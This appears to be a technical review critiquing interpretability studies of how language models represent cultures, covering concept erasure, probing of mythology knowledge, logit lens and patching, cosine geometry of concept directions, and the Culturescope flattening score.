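The original method finds a direction that predicts the property, removes it from the vectors, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this to BERT, an older Google model. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information didn't hurt BERT's word predictions, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% correct. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model relied on the property.

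Removing directions can damage a model whatever information they contain, so the method also needs controls. One control removes the same number of random directions. Another gives the erased label back to the model and retrains its last step to see whether performance recovers.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the study with two more precise methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of erasure, with the accuracy after erasing the same number of random directions in brackets. The unaltered model scored 94.1%.

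| Erased property | Repeated removal | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

Repeated removal took out so many directions that, for two of the three properties, removing random directions did even more damage. Its large drops are therefore weak evidence about those properties. The more precise methods caused much smaller drops, but still clearly larger than those from removing random directions, so the model seems to use this information.

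Mean projection removes the directions that separate each group's average from the average of the others. The theory behind LEACE explains why averages are enough. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when every group has the same average vector. The method makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change:

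*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and *W* now stands for a rescaling that makes the data vary equally in every direction, not for the probe's weights. *P* keeps only the part in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose the vectors for Finnish names average (5, 2), those for Greek names average (1, 2), the two groups are the same size, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The overall average is then (3, 2), and LEACE sets the first coordinate of every vector to 3 and leaves the second unchanged. With ten cultures, LEACE removes at most nine directions.

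Giving two groups the same average does not remove all the information that distinguishes them. If four Finnish names had the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 on some coordinate and four Greek names all had the value 1, both groups would average 1, but a randomly chosen Greek name would have a higher value than a randomly chosen Finnish name 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about rankings, and a non-linear part of the model could use such differences. Later layers may also recover the information from other tokens, which is why *LEACE* includes a version that erases it at every layer.

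Chelombitko and colleagues did not try erasure. A useful experiment would erase the ten cultures from the models' vectors for mythology questions and test whether the models start naming figures from the wrong tradition. Erasing random directions would again be the minimum control.

### Eighteen models, ten mythologies

The study tested models from eight families, with between 1.2 and 34 billion parameters. In the generation test, the models answered five wordings of questions such as "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the smith of the gods?" An entry counted as correct if at least three of the five answers matched the recorded name, allowing small differences in spelling.

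The multiple-choice test listed the ten figures who fill the same role in the ten traditions. Guessing would therefore score 0.10, as with the probe. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Generation in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
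| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Mean of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Larger models in a family had a smaller gap between probe and generation, but the gap did not close in any family. It fell from 0.70 in the smallest Llama to 0.63 in the largest. The figures for Gemma are inconsistent, because Gemma-4-31B has an output score of 0.43 in the main results and 0.36 in the comparison of model sizes. The 0.36 matches the model's score on native-language questions, although the size comparison is supposed to use the better of the two languages. The gap in the Gemma family shrinks from 0.34 to 0.26 if the score is 0.43, but hardly shrinks if it is 0.36.

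The Gemma models also show that a model can have more knowledge than its probe score suggests. They have the four lowest probe scores, yet Gemma-4-31B picked the right name 95% of the time and had the best score for generation. More training names would probably have raised the probe scores, since the score for Gemma-4-26B rose from 0.61 to 0.69 when the researchers used all the training entries instead of three-quarters of them.

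They then sorted every entry by whether the probe and the model's answer were correct:

| Probe | Answer | The researchers' label | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Preserved | 5% to 24%, depending on the model |
| Right | Wrong | DecodingSuppressed | 65% on average |
| Wrong | Right | SurfaceLuck | 6% or less |
| Wrong | Wrong | RepresentationallyFlat | 18% on average |

The researchers treat "DecodingSuppressed", the largest group in every model, as their main evidence, but its size follows almost entirely from the overall scores. The two groups with wrong answers make up 83% of entries. If the probe is right on 79% of all entries, at least 62% must have both a correct probe and a wrong answer, and the actual share is 65%.

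The averages also suggest that whether the probe classifies a figure correctly is nearly unrelated to whether the model names it. If the probe was right on 79% of entries, about 14% must be "Preserved" and 3% "SurfaceLuck". In that case, the models named about one in six of the figures that the probe classified correctly, and about one in six of those it got wrong. Rounding makes these numbers rough, and averages can hide a relationship within individual models. Still, one would expect a larger difference if a clear internal representation of a figure's culture helped the model name the figure.

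These shares also imply that the models answered correctly only 17% of the time, not 26%. The researchers rescored the answers, so the classification may use the earlier scores.

### Recognising a name and recalling it

The probe only has to recognise "Ilmarinen" as Finnish, whereas the model has to produce the name. Many people could recognise the name as Finnish but couldn't come up with it themselves, and it would be odd to say that they knew the answer but failed to put it into words.

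A model can therefore fall into the "DecodingSuppressed" group without having learned the relevant fact. It might have learned that Ilmarinen is Finnish but not that he is a smith. The probe can't detect this gap because its vectors contain no information about the role.

The multiple-choice test partly answers this objection. Most models can match names to cultures when given the names, so the probe is not just picking up information that the models can't use. In five models, multiple choice beat the probe. The difference between 0.79 and 0.67 is therefore too small and inconsistent to show that models generally fail to read out what they encode. Some of the low scores also reflect problems with the answer format. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, rarely responded with a letter.

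But the test doesn't remove the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. All ten options fill the same role, so a model can choose correctly by knowing only which name is Finnish. The remaining drop, from 0.67 to 0.26, comes when the model has to supply the name and connect it to the role. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute this drop to suppression during generation, but the model could equally be failing to retrieve the name.

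Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with facts unrelated to cultural defaults. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

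The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were nearly as likely as popular ones to be stored, but much harder to recall. Reversing a question made it harder to answer in open-ended form but no harder as multiple choice. The identity of a lesser-known sky god may simply be another rare fact that the model learned from sentences starting with the god's name.

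This supports part of the mythology study's conclusion, since a wrong answer often doesn't mean the knowledge is missing. But it places the difficulty in recall, and it doesn't show that the small models in the mythology study had stored these facts. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. The mythology study switched reasoning off in the Qwen 3.6 models, so it doesn't show how many names they could have recovered by reasoning.

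Flaws in the answer key also lower the score for generation but barely affect the probe. The key accepts Apollo as the Greek sun god and uses Helios as the answer to a separate question about the origin of the sun, so a model that names Helios as the sun god gets no credit for a good answer. For the Egyptian who stole fire, the key has "Prometheus-equivalent", because Egyptian tradition has no such figure.

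The models also show little sign of replacing less familiar figures with Greek ones when they answer freely. When all five answers to a question were wrong, they began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The researchers do report this replacement in multiple choice, where 49% of the wrong answers to Roman questions were the Greek figure in the same role. But five of the 27 Roman figures have the same name as their Greek counterpart. If that name appeared twice among the options and the models chose each copy equally often, this alone would explain nearly half of those errors.

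### When the name appears inside the model

The researchers also looked for the depth at which the right name emerges, using a method known as the logit lens. Normally, only the last layer's vector goes through the model's final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which scores every token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the vector *h* after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = *U* · norm(*h*ₗ)

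*U* is the unembedding matrix. If the first token of "Ilmarinen" has the highest lens score after layer 30 of 32, we treat the name as present at that depth.

In every model, the first token of the right name became the top-ranked token for at least 5% of entries only in the last 12% of the layers. The probe's accuracy peaked earlier in most models, often in the first half of the network. Chelombitko and colleagues infer that the models encode a culture first and decode it later.

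But the two measurements come from different prompts. The probe's peak shows how early a model recognises a name it has just read, while the lens shows when the model produces a name that isn't in the question. An early probe peak therefore doesn't mean that the model already represented the answer before the lens detected it.

The lens is also unreliable in the middle of a network. Training doesn't require the vectors there to work with the unembedding matrix, so they may encode the name in a form that the matrix can't decode. The researchers acknowledge this and use the lens only to compare the order of events. A tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, would help. A comparison with ordinary facts such as capital cities would also help, because any answer may normally emerge late.

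The format can easily interfere. Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, tended to begin its replies with a phrase like "Here is the answer", so the lens returned "Here" at every layer. The researchers had to give the model a plain sentence to complete instead.

They also patched vectors between prompts about two cultures and recorded how often the model came to prefer the source culture's name. The median peak rate was 0.75, and the median depth of the peak was 89%. They tested every fourth layer, using only five roles and four pairs of cultures, so each rate is based on 20 cases. In six models the peak was at the last layer, where the patch just copies the source run's answer. The value reported for Qwen-3.6-27B is a logit lens estimate, not a patching result.

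The conclusion that the unembedding causes the failure goes well beyond this evidence. Supporting it would require showing that the final vector contains the right name and that the unembedding fails to turn it into the right token. The failure could just as well happen earlier, if attention and the MLPs never bring the name to the end of the prompt.

A probe on the question itself would be a better test. The researcher could take the vector at the end of "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the smith of the gods?" and train a linear map from such vectors to the vectors of the correct names. On held-out roles, the predicted vector should be closer to "Ilmarinen" than to other Finnish figures. Success even when the model answered incorrectly would greatly strengthen the case for a failure of readout. Even then, the study would differ from Yu and colleagues' work on everyday culture,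 which finds that cultures merge inside the representation itself.

### Asking in English and in the culture's own language

The models also answered the questions in languages associated with each tradition, such as Modern Greek, Italian for Roman mythology and Arabic for Egyptian. On average they did slightly better in English, with 0.23 correct compared with 0.19. The difference varied by tradition:

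| Tradition | Advantage of English |
|---|---|
| Greek | +0.24 |
| Egyptian | +0.18 |
| Roman | +0.09 |
| Japanese | +0.04 |
| Norse | +0.03 |
| Ukrainian | +0.02 |
| Indian | −0.01 |
| Mesopotamian | −0.04 |
| Finnish | −0.06 |
| Chinese | −0.07 |

Mesopotamian is a control, because both sets of questions were in English and differed only in wording. Its difference of 0.04 gives a rough idea of how much wording alone can matter. The Greek and Egyptian differences are much larger than that, but the advantages of Finnish and Chinese are not.

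Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that the pattern follows the language in which people mostly write about each mythology. This is plausible, but translation quality could also contribute. A language model translated the questions into seven of the nine languages, and native speakers haven't checked the translations. The Finnish template adds the genitive ending "n" to each description, which won't always produce correct Finnish.

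Changing the language affected which questions the models got right. Correctness on two wordings of a question had a correlation of 0.57 when the wordings were in the same language and 0.29 when they were in different languages. An inability to read a language probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a model would then tend to get all the wordings in that language wrong. Counting an entry as correct if the model succeeded in either language raised the average from 0.26 to 0.34.

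That comparison gives the two languages ten attempts together but English alone only five. The researchers therefore wrote five more English wordings and tested them on 12 models. Ten attempts split between two languages produced the right name at least once for 50% of entries, compared with 45% for ten attempts in English. When they required at least six correct answers out of ten, English alone did better, at 17% to 13%. So switching languages helps models produce more of the right names at least once, but not consistently.

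The researchers conclude that each language gives access to a different part of the same internal representation. But they ran the probe only on English sentences, so they didn't test whether the languages share a representation. Training a probe on English sentences and testing it on Finnish ones would be a simple first step.

Repeated questioning probably gives better evidence of hidden knowledge than the probe does. In those 12 models, nearly half the names appeared at least once in ten English attempts, which would be hard to explain if the models had never learned them. Lucky guesses or the lenient scoring could explain some cases, but the models seem to have stored many of these names and to retrieve them only with certain wordings.

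## Measuring directions, distances and overlap between cultures

The mythology probes could tell ten traditions apart, but they didn't measure which ones the models represent as similar. Geometric methods do this by giving each culture a direction or a point in activation space and measuring the angles and distances between them. The results depend so heavily on the definition of similarity that the same two cultures can look nearly identical under one definition and opposed under another.

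### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, moving a vector along a fixed direction changes one concept, such as the country a text is about. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) made this precise for concepts with two values. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates one of their conditions, causal selectivity. If ℓ is the model's vector for a text, *d* is a concept's direction and *z* is an unrelated concept, then for any strength α:

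Pr(*z* | ℓ + α*d*) = Pr(*z* | ℓ)

For example, a direction for Turkey should make Turkish content more likely without also making the past tense more likely.

Researchers usually compare two directions *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

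A model's behaviour doesn't determine the cosine between two concept directions. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the text's final vector λ with the token's unembedding vector γ. For any invertible matrix *A*, we could replace γ with *A*(γ − γ₀) and λ with *A*⁻ᵀλ without changing any probability. (Subtracting the constant γ₀ shifts all the scores equally, which doesn't affect the probabilities.) Suppose *A* triples the first coordinate of every γ, so the first coordinate of λ shrinks to a third. Two concept directions that were (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Two concepts could therefore look related in one model and unrelated in another, even if both models answer every prompt identically.

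Park and colleagues' solution, the causal inner product, uses one particular *A*. As Kozlowski and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. This step, called whitening, makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. The aim is to put concepts that can change independently at right angles, so that steering one has little effect on the others.

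When Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening, the average correlation between the model's semantic axes and human ratings fell by about 20%. People tend to rate soft things as kind, and whitening removes some of this real association. The causal inner product relies on the unembedding matrix, which acts only after the last layer, but most studies of culture measure vectors in the middle layers.

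*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Researchers should therefore state whether rotating, stretching or shifting the space changes their measurements.

### The part that cultures share

Shifting matters most for culture. Suppose (3, 1) is a direction for Turkey and (3, −1) is one for Russia, where the first coordinate means only "not American". The table shows three ways to compare them. The whitened row is calculated for vectors that vary three times as widely along the first coordinate as along the second.

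| Treatment | Turkey | Russia | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Whitened | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Shared mean removed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The plain cosine makes Turkey and Russia look alike because both differ from the United States. The centred cosine of −1 is also uninformative about them, because any two different vectors become exact opposites once we subtract their average. This effect weakens with more cultures. If *n* centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three cultures and −0.08 for 14. So after centring, only the differences between the pairs' cosines are informative, and adding or dropping one culture changes them all.

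Subtracting the same reference from every culture can also create similarity between unrelated ones. Suppose the vectors for Turkey, Russia and the United States have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. "Turkey minus United States" and "Russia minus United States" share the "minus United States" term, which gives them a cosine of 0.5. A study that measures every country against one reference should therefore treat 0.5, not 0, as the cosine expected for unrelated cultures.

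### What a study of moral concepts reveals about the method

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much such choices matter, using the same tools on moral concepts instead of countries. Its six concepts (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of the concerns behind moral judgements. Each concept has 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. At each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson trained one linear probe per concept on 32 of the 40 pairs and treated the probe's weights as the concept's direction.

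For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also built directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, in two ways.

| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral | A matched partner for each sentence | 0.013 |
| Six moral | A matched partner for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral | One set of 40, shared by all the concepts | 0.53 |

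With a shared neutral set, unrelated concepts had an average cosine close to the 0.5 in the hypothetical example. With matched partners, this similarity vanished, but the moral concepts still had something in common. That could be emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences are often emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences without moral content.

Measurements also depend on how a direction is calculated. The main alternative to using probe weights is the difference of means, which is used to compute steering vectors. Suppose two groups' averages differ by 2 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, but the within-group variance is 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The difference of means gives (2, 2). A classifier that accounts for the variance divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 2). In the moral study, the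 two methods' directions for the same concept had a cosine of only about 0.7. At layer 0, the average cosine between concepts was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of means.

The choice of texts may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 short moral stories that other researchers had written and validated. The cosine between the new and original directions for the same concept was only 0.07 to 0.21. Within a single set of texts, directions for different concepts had an average cosine of at least 0.41 at the layers reported. The texts therefore seem to have shaped the directions more than the concepts did, although using only five stories per concept makes the results quite noisy. Reblitz-Richardson takes the small positive values as evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. A study that derives a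 direction for Indonesia from one benchmark should check it against a direction derived from another.

Random directions are too weak a baseline here, as random neurons were in the masking studies. For moral dilemmas that set two concepts against each other, such as care and authority, about 11.8% of the dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two concepts. That is more than a hundred times the 0.1% expected for a random direction, but only 2.7 times the 4.4% found for planes formed by two concepts that the dilemma did not involve.

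### Semantic axes and American associations

Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the angles between axes in Llama models with survey answers from 1,750 Americans. They built each of the 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, from ten pairs of antonyms. When two axes had a high cosine in the model, the matching survey scales tended to be strongly correlated.

The researchers then used principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the 32 axes were all equally long and at right angles to each other, any three components would explain 9.4% of the variation. The first three explained more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

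The model's first component matched the survey's, which runs from bad to good, but the second and third matched less well. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of components from each set that correlate most strongly. All three correlations were high. However, because the method maximizes correlation, it would find some even between unrelated sets, especially with only 32 axes.

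These results don't show that the models represent specifically American associations. Kozlowski and colleagues note that psychologists have found the same three-part structure (good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive) in many countries. A test for an American default would have to focus on words that Americans and people elsewhere rate differently.

### Comparing a map of countries with a survey

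Another approach is to measure the distance between every pair of countries in the model and compare these distances with those from a survey. Arif and colleagues averaged the vector at the start of the answer over each country's scenarios, then calculated cosine distances between the averages. For the 43 countries that the World Values Survey covers, the correlation with the survey's distances was 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 in Qwen-3.5-27B.

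The 43 countries form 903 pairs, which are not independent because each country appears in 42 of them. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the country names in one of the two sets of distances, recalculating the correlation and repeating this thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one.

A permutation test needs enough items to shuffle. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing the predicted grouping with every other way of splitting the six concepts into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits in total, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual values were between 0.40 and 0.80, so the study found no sign of the predicted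 groups, but it couldn't have confirmed them either.

Even a highly significant match between two maps doesn't show that the model has learned values. Neighbouring countries often share a language and a history, and people tend to write about them together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined older word vectors that involve no processing of context. A word's similarity to various place names correlated with the places' latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words stated a coordinate. A comparison with the World Values Survey should therefore control at least for geography and language.

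The scenarios in Arif and colleagues' map come from each country's own profile, so two countries may also be close because their profiles discuss similar subjects. Using the same scenarios with all 43 country names would remove this problem.

Arif and colleagues also found that the further the vector moved when they named a country, the more the model's advice for that country improved. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the three models, and from 0.40 to 0.59 without the five English-speaking countries. This is still a correlation, since they didn't change the distance and observe the effect.

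Models can map cultures quite accurately in their answers. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), four models' answers to questions about named countries placed those countries an average of 0.153 to 0.238 units from their latest positions on the survey's cultural map, while the average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre. These were mostly larger commercial models, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a model may still have the information when the match inside it is weak, because cosine distance depends on everything in the vector, including topic and wording, and values may be only a small part of that.

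### African languages and a regional hub

*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) tests whether Gemma 4 31B represents the contrast between Africa and the West in the same way across languages. Said and Shock inserted 22 African and 22 Western names (of cities, languages, foods and landmarks) into 37 sentence templates. One of the resulting sentences describes Bamako as being in a region with a distinctive physical environment. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the sentences into nine African languages and into Danish, Finnish and Quechua.

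To get a direction for each language, the researchers subtracted the average vector of its Western sentences from that of its African ones. Each language had its own Western sentences, so the directions share no common reference. The table shows average cosines between the languages' directions at some of the 60 layers, numbered from 0. Niger-Congo and Afro-Asiatic are language families.

| Layer | Two African languages | One Niger-Congo, one Afro-Asiatic | One African, one non-African |
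|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| 14 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.540 |
| 19 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.345 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.630 | 0.282 |
| 34 | 0.453 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| 59 | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.742 |

Said and Shock call the greater similarity among African languages a "regional semantic hub". This similarity is greatest at layers 14 to 24, where African languages from different families are as similar to each other as African languages are in general, so shared ancestry can't explain it. Ancestry still seems to matter a little. Among three Nigerian languages, Yoruba and Igbo, which are related, were closer to each other than to Hausa at 11 of the 12 layers tested, by an average of 0.116.

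The statistical tests are less reliable than they look, because the 36 pairs of African languages are formed from only nine directions. One result that the paper calls inconclusive may reflect a test with too few pairs. The researchers compared pairs of Afro-Asiatic languages with pairs of one Afro-Asiatic and one non-African language, and none of the 12 layers passed the significance threshold. With three pairs against nine, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/220. After correction for testing 12 layers, this becomes 0.055, which is the value reported for layers 14, 19 and 24, so those layers gave the strongest result the test allowed.

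These results don't establish that the hub is cultural. The directions separate 22 names from 22 other names, and some of the sentences containing them are absurd, because the template about Bamako's surroundings is also filled with "couscous". The names alone can't explain the gap, because the Danish, Finnish and Quechua sentences use them too. Translation might explain it, since the paper reports no independent human check of the translations and Gemini may write several African languages in a similar way. The way the model splits words into tokens might also explain it. Quechua is the only non-African language in the comparison with little digital text, and one language isn't enough to rule these explanations out.

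The study also compared how closely Gemma and Aya Expanse 32B match English sentences with their translations. One measure, Procrustes, rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and records how much difference is left. Another, SVCCA, finds combinations of coordinates that rise and fall together, regardless of their size. At all nine depths compared, Gemma scored higher on Procrustes and Aya scored higher on SVCCA, so which model's representations are closer to English depends on the measure.

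A separate experiment steered Gemma in English. Said and Shock used 200 pairs of sentences per country to calculate directions for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, each relative to Western counterparts, and added them at layer 24. When prompted for the nickname of "this country's" football team, the unsteered model named Australia's Socceroos. The steered model correctly named the Super Eagles for Nigeria, the Black Stars for Ghana, the Harambee Stars for Kenya and Bafana Bafana for South Africa.

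Between 68% and 89% of the steered answers matched the intended country according to a word list or a language model judge, compared with 4% to 8% for random directions. When a match required both, the figures were 44% to 62%. The researchers chose the steering strength on the same prompts they used for scoring, which raises the results somewhat. They also didn't compare steering with naming the country in the prompt.

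At a moderate strength, steering with the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of answers and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. At a higher strength, the Nigerian share fell to 15.0%. A large "not Western" part shared by the directions could explain the confusion, as in the example of Turkey and Russia. Subtracting the average of the four directions before steering would test this. The experiment is not evidence for or against the regional hub, because it used different directions and only English.

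### Culturescope and the flattening score

Instead of measuring angles, Yu and colleagues have the model put its own internal vectors into words. They call the method Culturescope and use it to study "cultural flattening", in which a model blurs a culture's distinctive traits into those of a dominant one. It has three steps:

1. The model answers an open question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday. At each layer, the researchers add up the vectors of the nouns and verbs in its answer.
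2. They give the model an inspection prompt, which lists associated words and ends in a placeholder, "x". They replace the vector at the placeholder with the sum from the same layer, and the model continues the list.
3. They compare each item with the original question using a separate text-similarity model and keep items that score above average.

When the model answered "Zakynthos", the lists included Santorini, Crete, Turkey and Istanbul.

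The flattening score starts from how often each item *k* appears for each culture *y*, written *g*. If *N*ᵧ is the number of items for culture *y* and *N* the number for all cultures, the expected count is:

*E*ₖᵧ = *N*ᵧ × (total count of *k*) / *N*

The item's distinctiveness for that culture is:

χₖᵧ = max(0, *g*ₖᵧ − *E*ₖᵧ)² / *E*ₖᵧ

The score from culture *t* to culture *s* adds up the distinctiveness for *t* of every item that is also distinctive for *s*:

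*F*(*t* → *s*) = Σₖ χₖₜ × [1 if χₖₛ > 0, otherwise 0]

Suppose China, South Korea and Mexico have 100 items each, and "chopsticks" appears 20 times for China, 11 times for South Korea and never for Mexico. The expected count is 10.3 for each, so the item's distinctiveness is 9.04 for China and 0.04 for South Korea. The item adds 9.04 to the score from China to South Korea but only 0.04 to the score from South Korea to China. If it appeared 10 times for South Korea, it would add nothing to either score.

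Yu and colleagues found strong asymmetric links between related countries in Llama-3.1-8B, including from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. As the example shows, one extra mention can create a large asymmetry, so the direction of a link doesn't reveal which culture dominates. The paper's explanation is also hard to follow, because it describes *s* as the dominant culture, which would mean that South Korea flattens China and Azerbaijan flattens Iran.

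The score is designed to discount items that appear everywhere, so it can't detect a general Western bias. To look for one, Yu and colleagues measured the attention from the model's last token to each option when the model answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly. For questions about the three Asian regions, they compared attention to options from the same region with attention to European or American ones. Only 2 of the 18 comparisons across three models were statistically significant, about as many as one would expect by chance, and both were for South Asian questions in Qwen2.5.

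### Are low-resource cultures less affected?

Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had weak links to other cultures, and Yu and colleagues conclude that cultures with few language resources are less susceptible to flattening. They sensibly attribute this to the models knowing little about these cultures, not to fairness. But the score would produce the same pattern by itself, because it adds up contributions without adjusting for the length of the lists. A culture with half as many items gets roughly half the score for the same mix of words.

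They also cite the multiple-choice results, which give mixed support. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose the suspect wrong option than the average of the other wrong options.

| Suspect option comes from | Questions about | Llama-3.1 | Aya Expanse | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high-resource culture | Mid-resource cultures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A high-resource culture | Low-resource cultures | 2 | 1 | 4 |
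| A neighbouring culture | Mid-resource cultures | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| A neighbouring culture | Low-resource cultures | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Low-resource cultures were less often confused with their neighbours, but the preference for well-documented cultures was no weaker. The paper says none of the low-resource preferences were significant, yet its tables mark both of Qwen2.5's as significant. It also treats not finding more bias for low-resource cultures as confirmation that there is less, which doesn't follow.

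### Do shared words mean shared representations?

To test Culturescope, Yu and colleagues patched in random noise instead of real vectors, which made the lists less similar to the question (0.149, compared with 0.325 for real vectors in Llama). They also added the lists to benchmark questions. On BLEnD, this raised Llama's accuracy from 48.5% to 54.6%, with smaller gains in the other two models. On CAMeL-2, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 71.3% to 65.2% and hardly changed the others. The lists are therefore usually relevant to the question, but these tests don't show that the overlap between two lists measures the overlap between two representations.

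The vectors come from the model's answers, which is the simplest reason for doubt. If the model answers that retired men play chess in both Iran and Azerbaijan, the two countries' lists will overlap even if the model represents the countries very differently.

The inspection prompt can also add overlap. It already contains Turkey, Samsung and South Korea, and a model prompted to continue a list may repeat or extend those entries. The filter then favours items that resemble the question, which differs between two countries only in the country's name.

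Some overlap is also correct, since people use chopsticks in both China and South Korea and celebrate Nowruz in both Iran and Azerbaijan. The score discounts what all cultures share but not what two neighbours share, so it can count accurate regional knowledge as flattening.

The words a model produces also don't follow the geometry closely. In the example of Turkey and Russia, the same two vectors would produce identical words for both countries if the prompt brings out the first coordinate, and different words if it brings out the second.

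Yu and colleagues' data allow a direct test. Their 14 cultures form 91 pairs. For each pair, one could compute the flattening score, averaged over both directions, and the cosine between the patched vectors after removing their shared mean, then use a permutation test to check whether the two measures agree across pairs. Leaving out questions where the two answers match would remove the most obvious shortcut, and using several inspection prompts would show how much the lists depend on the wording. Without this test, the evidence that cultures merge inside the representation is about as indirect as the evidence from mythology that they separate only at readout.

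The same problem affects distances between finished texts. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a Gemini model write 600 metaphors for ideas such as time and death, naming one of five countries or no country in each prompt. They measured distances with a separate embedding model, so the geometry is that model's rather than Gemini's. Metaphors written without a country were closer to the American ones than to another country's in 6 of 20 comparisons, and further away in 2. But 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death used the same image of a breaking clay pot. A single repeated image can increase a country's measured distance from the others, and that distance reflects the model's writing more than how it represents India.

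### When one direction is not enough

All these measures assume that a line or a point can represent a concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes exceptions, including the days of the week and the months of the year, which a model represents as circles.

Suppose a model represents the seasons as points on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). A linear probe can separate any season from the other three. But the step from spring to summer is (−1, 1), the step from autumn to winter is (1, −1), and the average of all four steps is zero. A difference of means would therefore find no direction for "the next season", even though the model represents the seasons in the correct order. A researcher looking for a direction that orders a country's festivals through the year could run into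 the same problem.

Concepts may also vary in different ways in different parts of the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions. They describe a vector *x* in region *k* as:

*x* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of *W*ₖ are ten directions that matter within it, *z* measures how far *x* lies along each of them, and ε is noise. One region covers films, and its directions separate genres. Another contains only uses of the word "National". Moving a vector towards a region's centre steered the models better than using SAE features did in most tested settings. The method also beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks that involved locating concepts.

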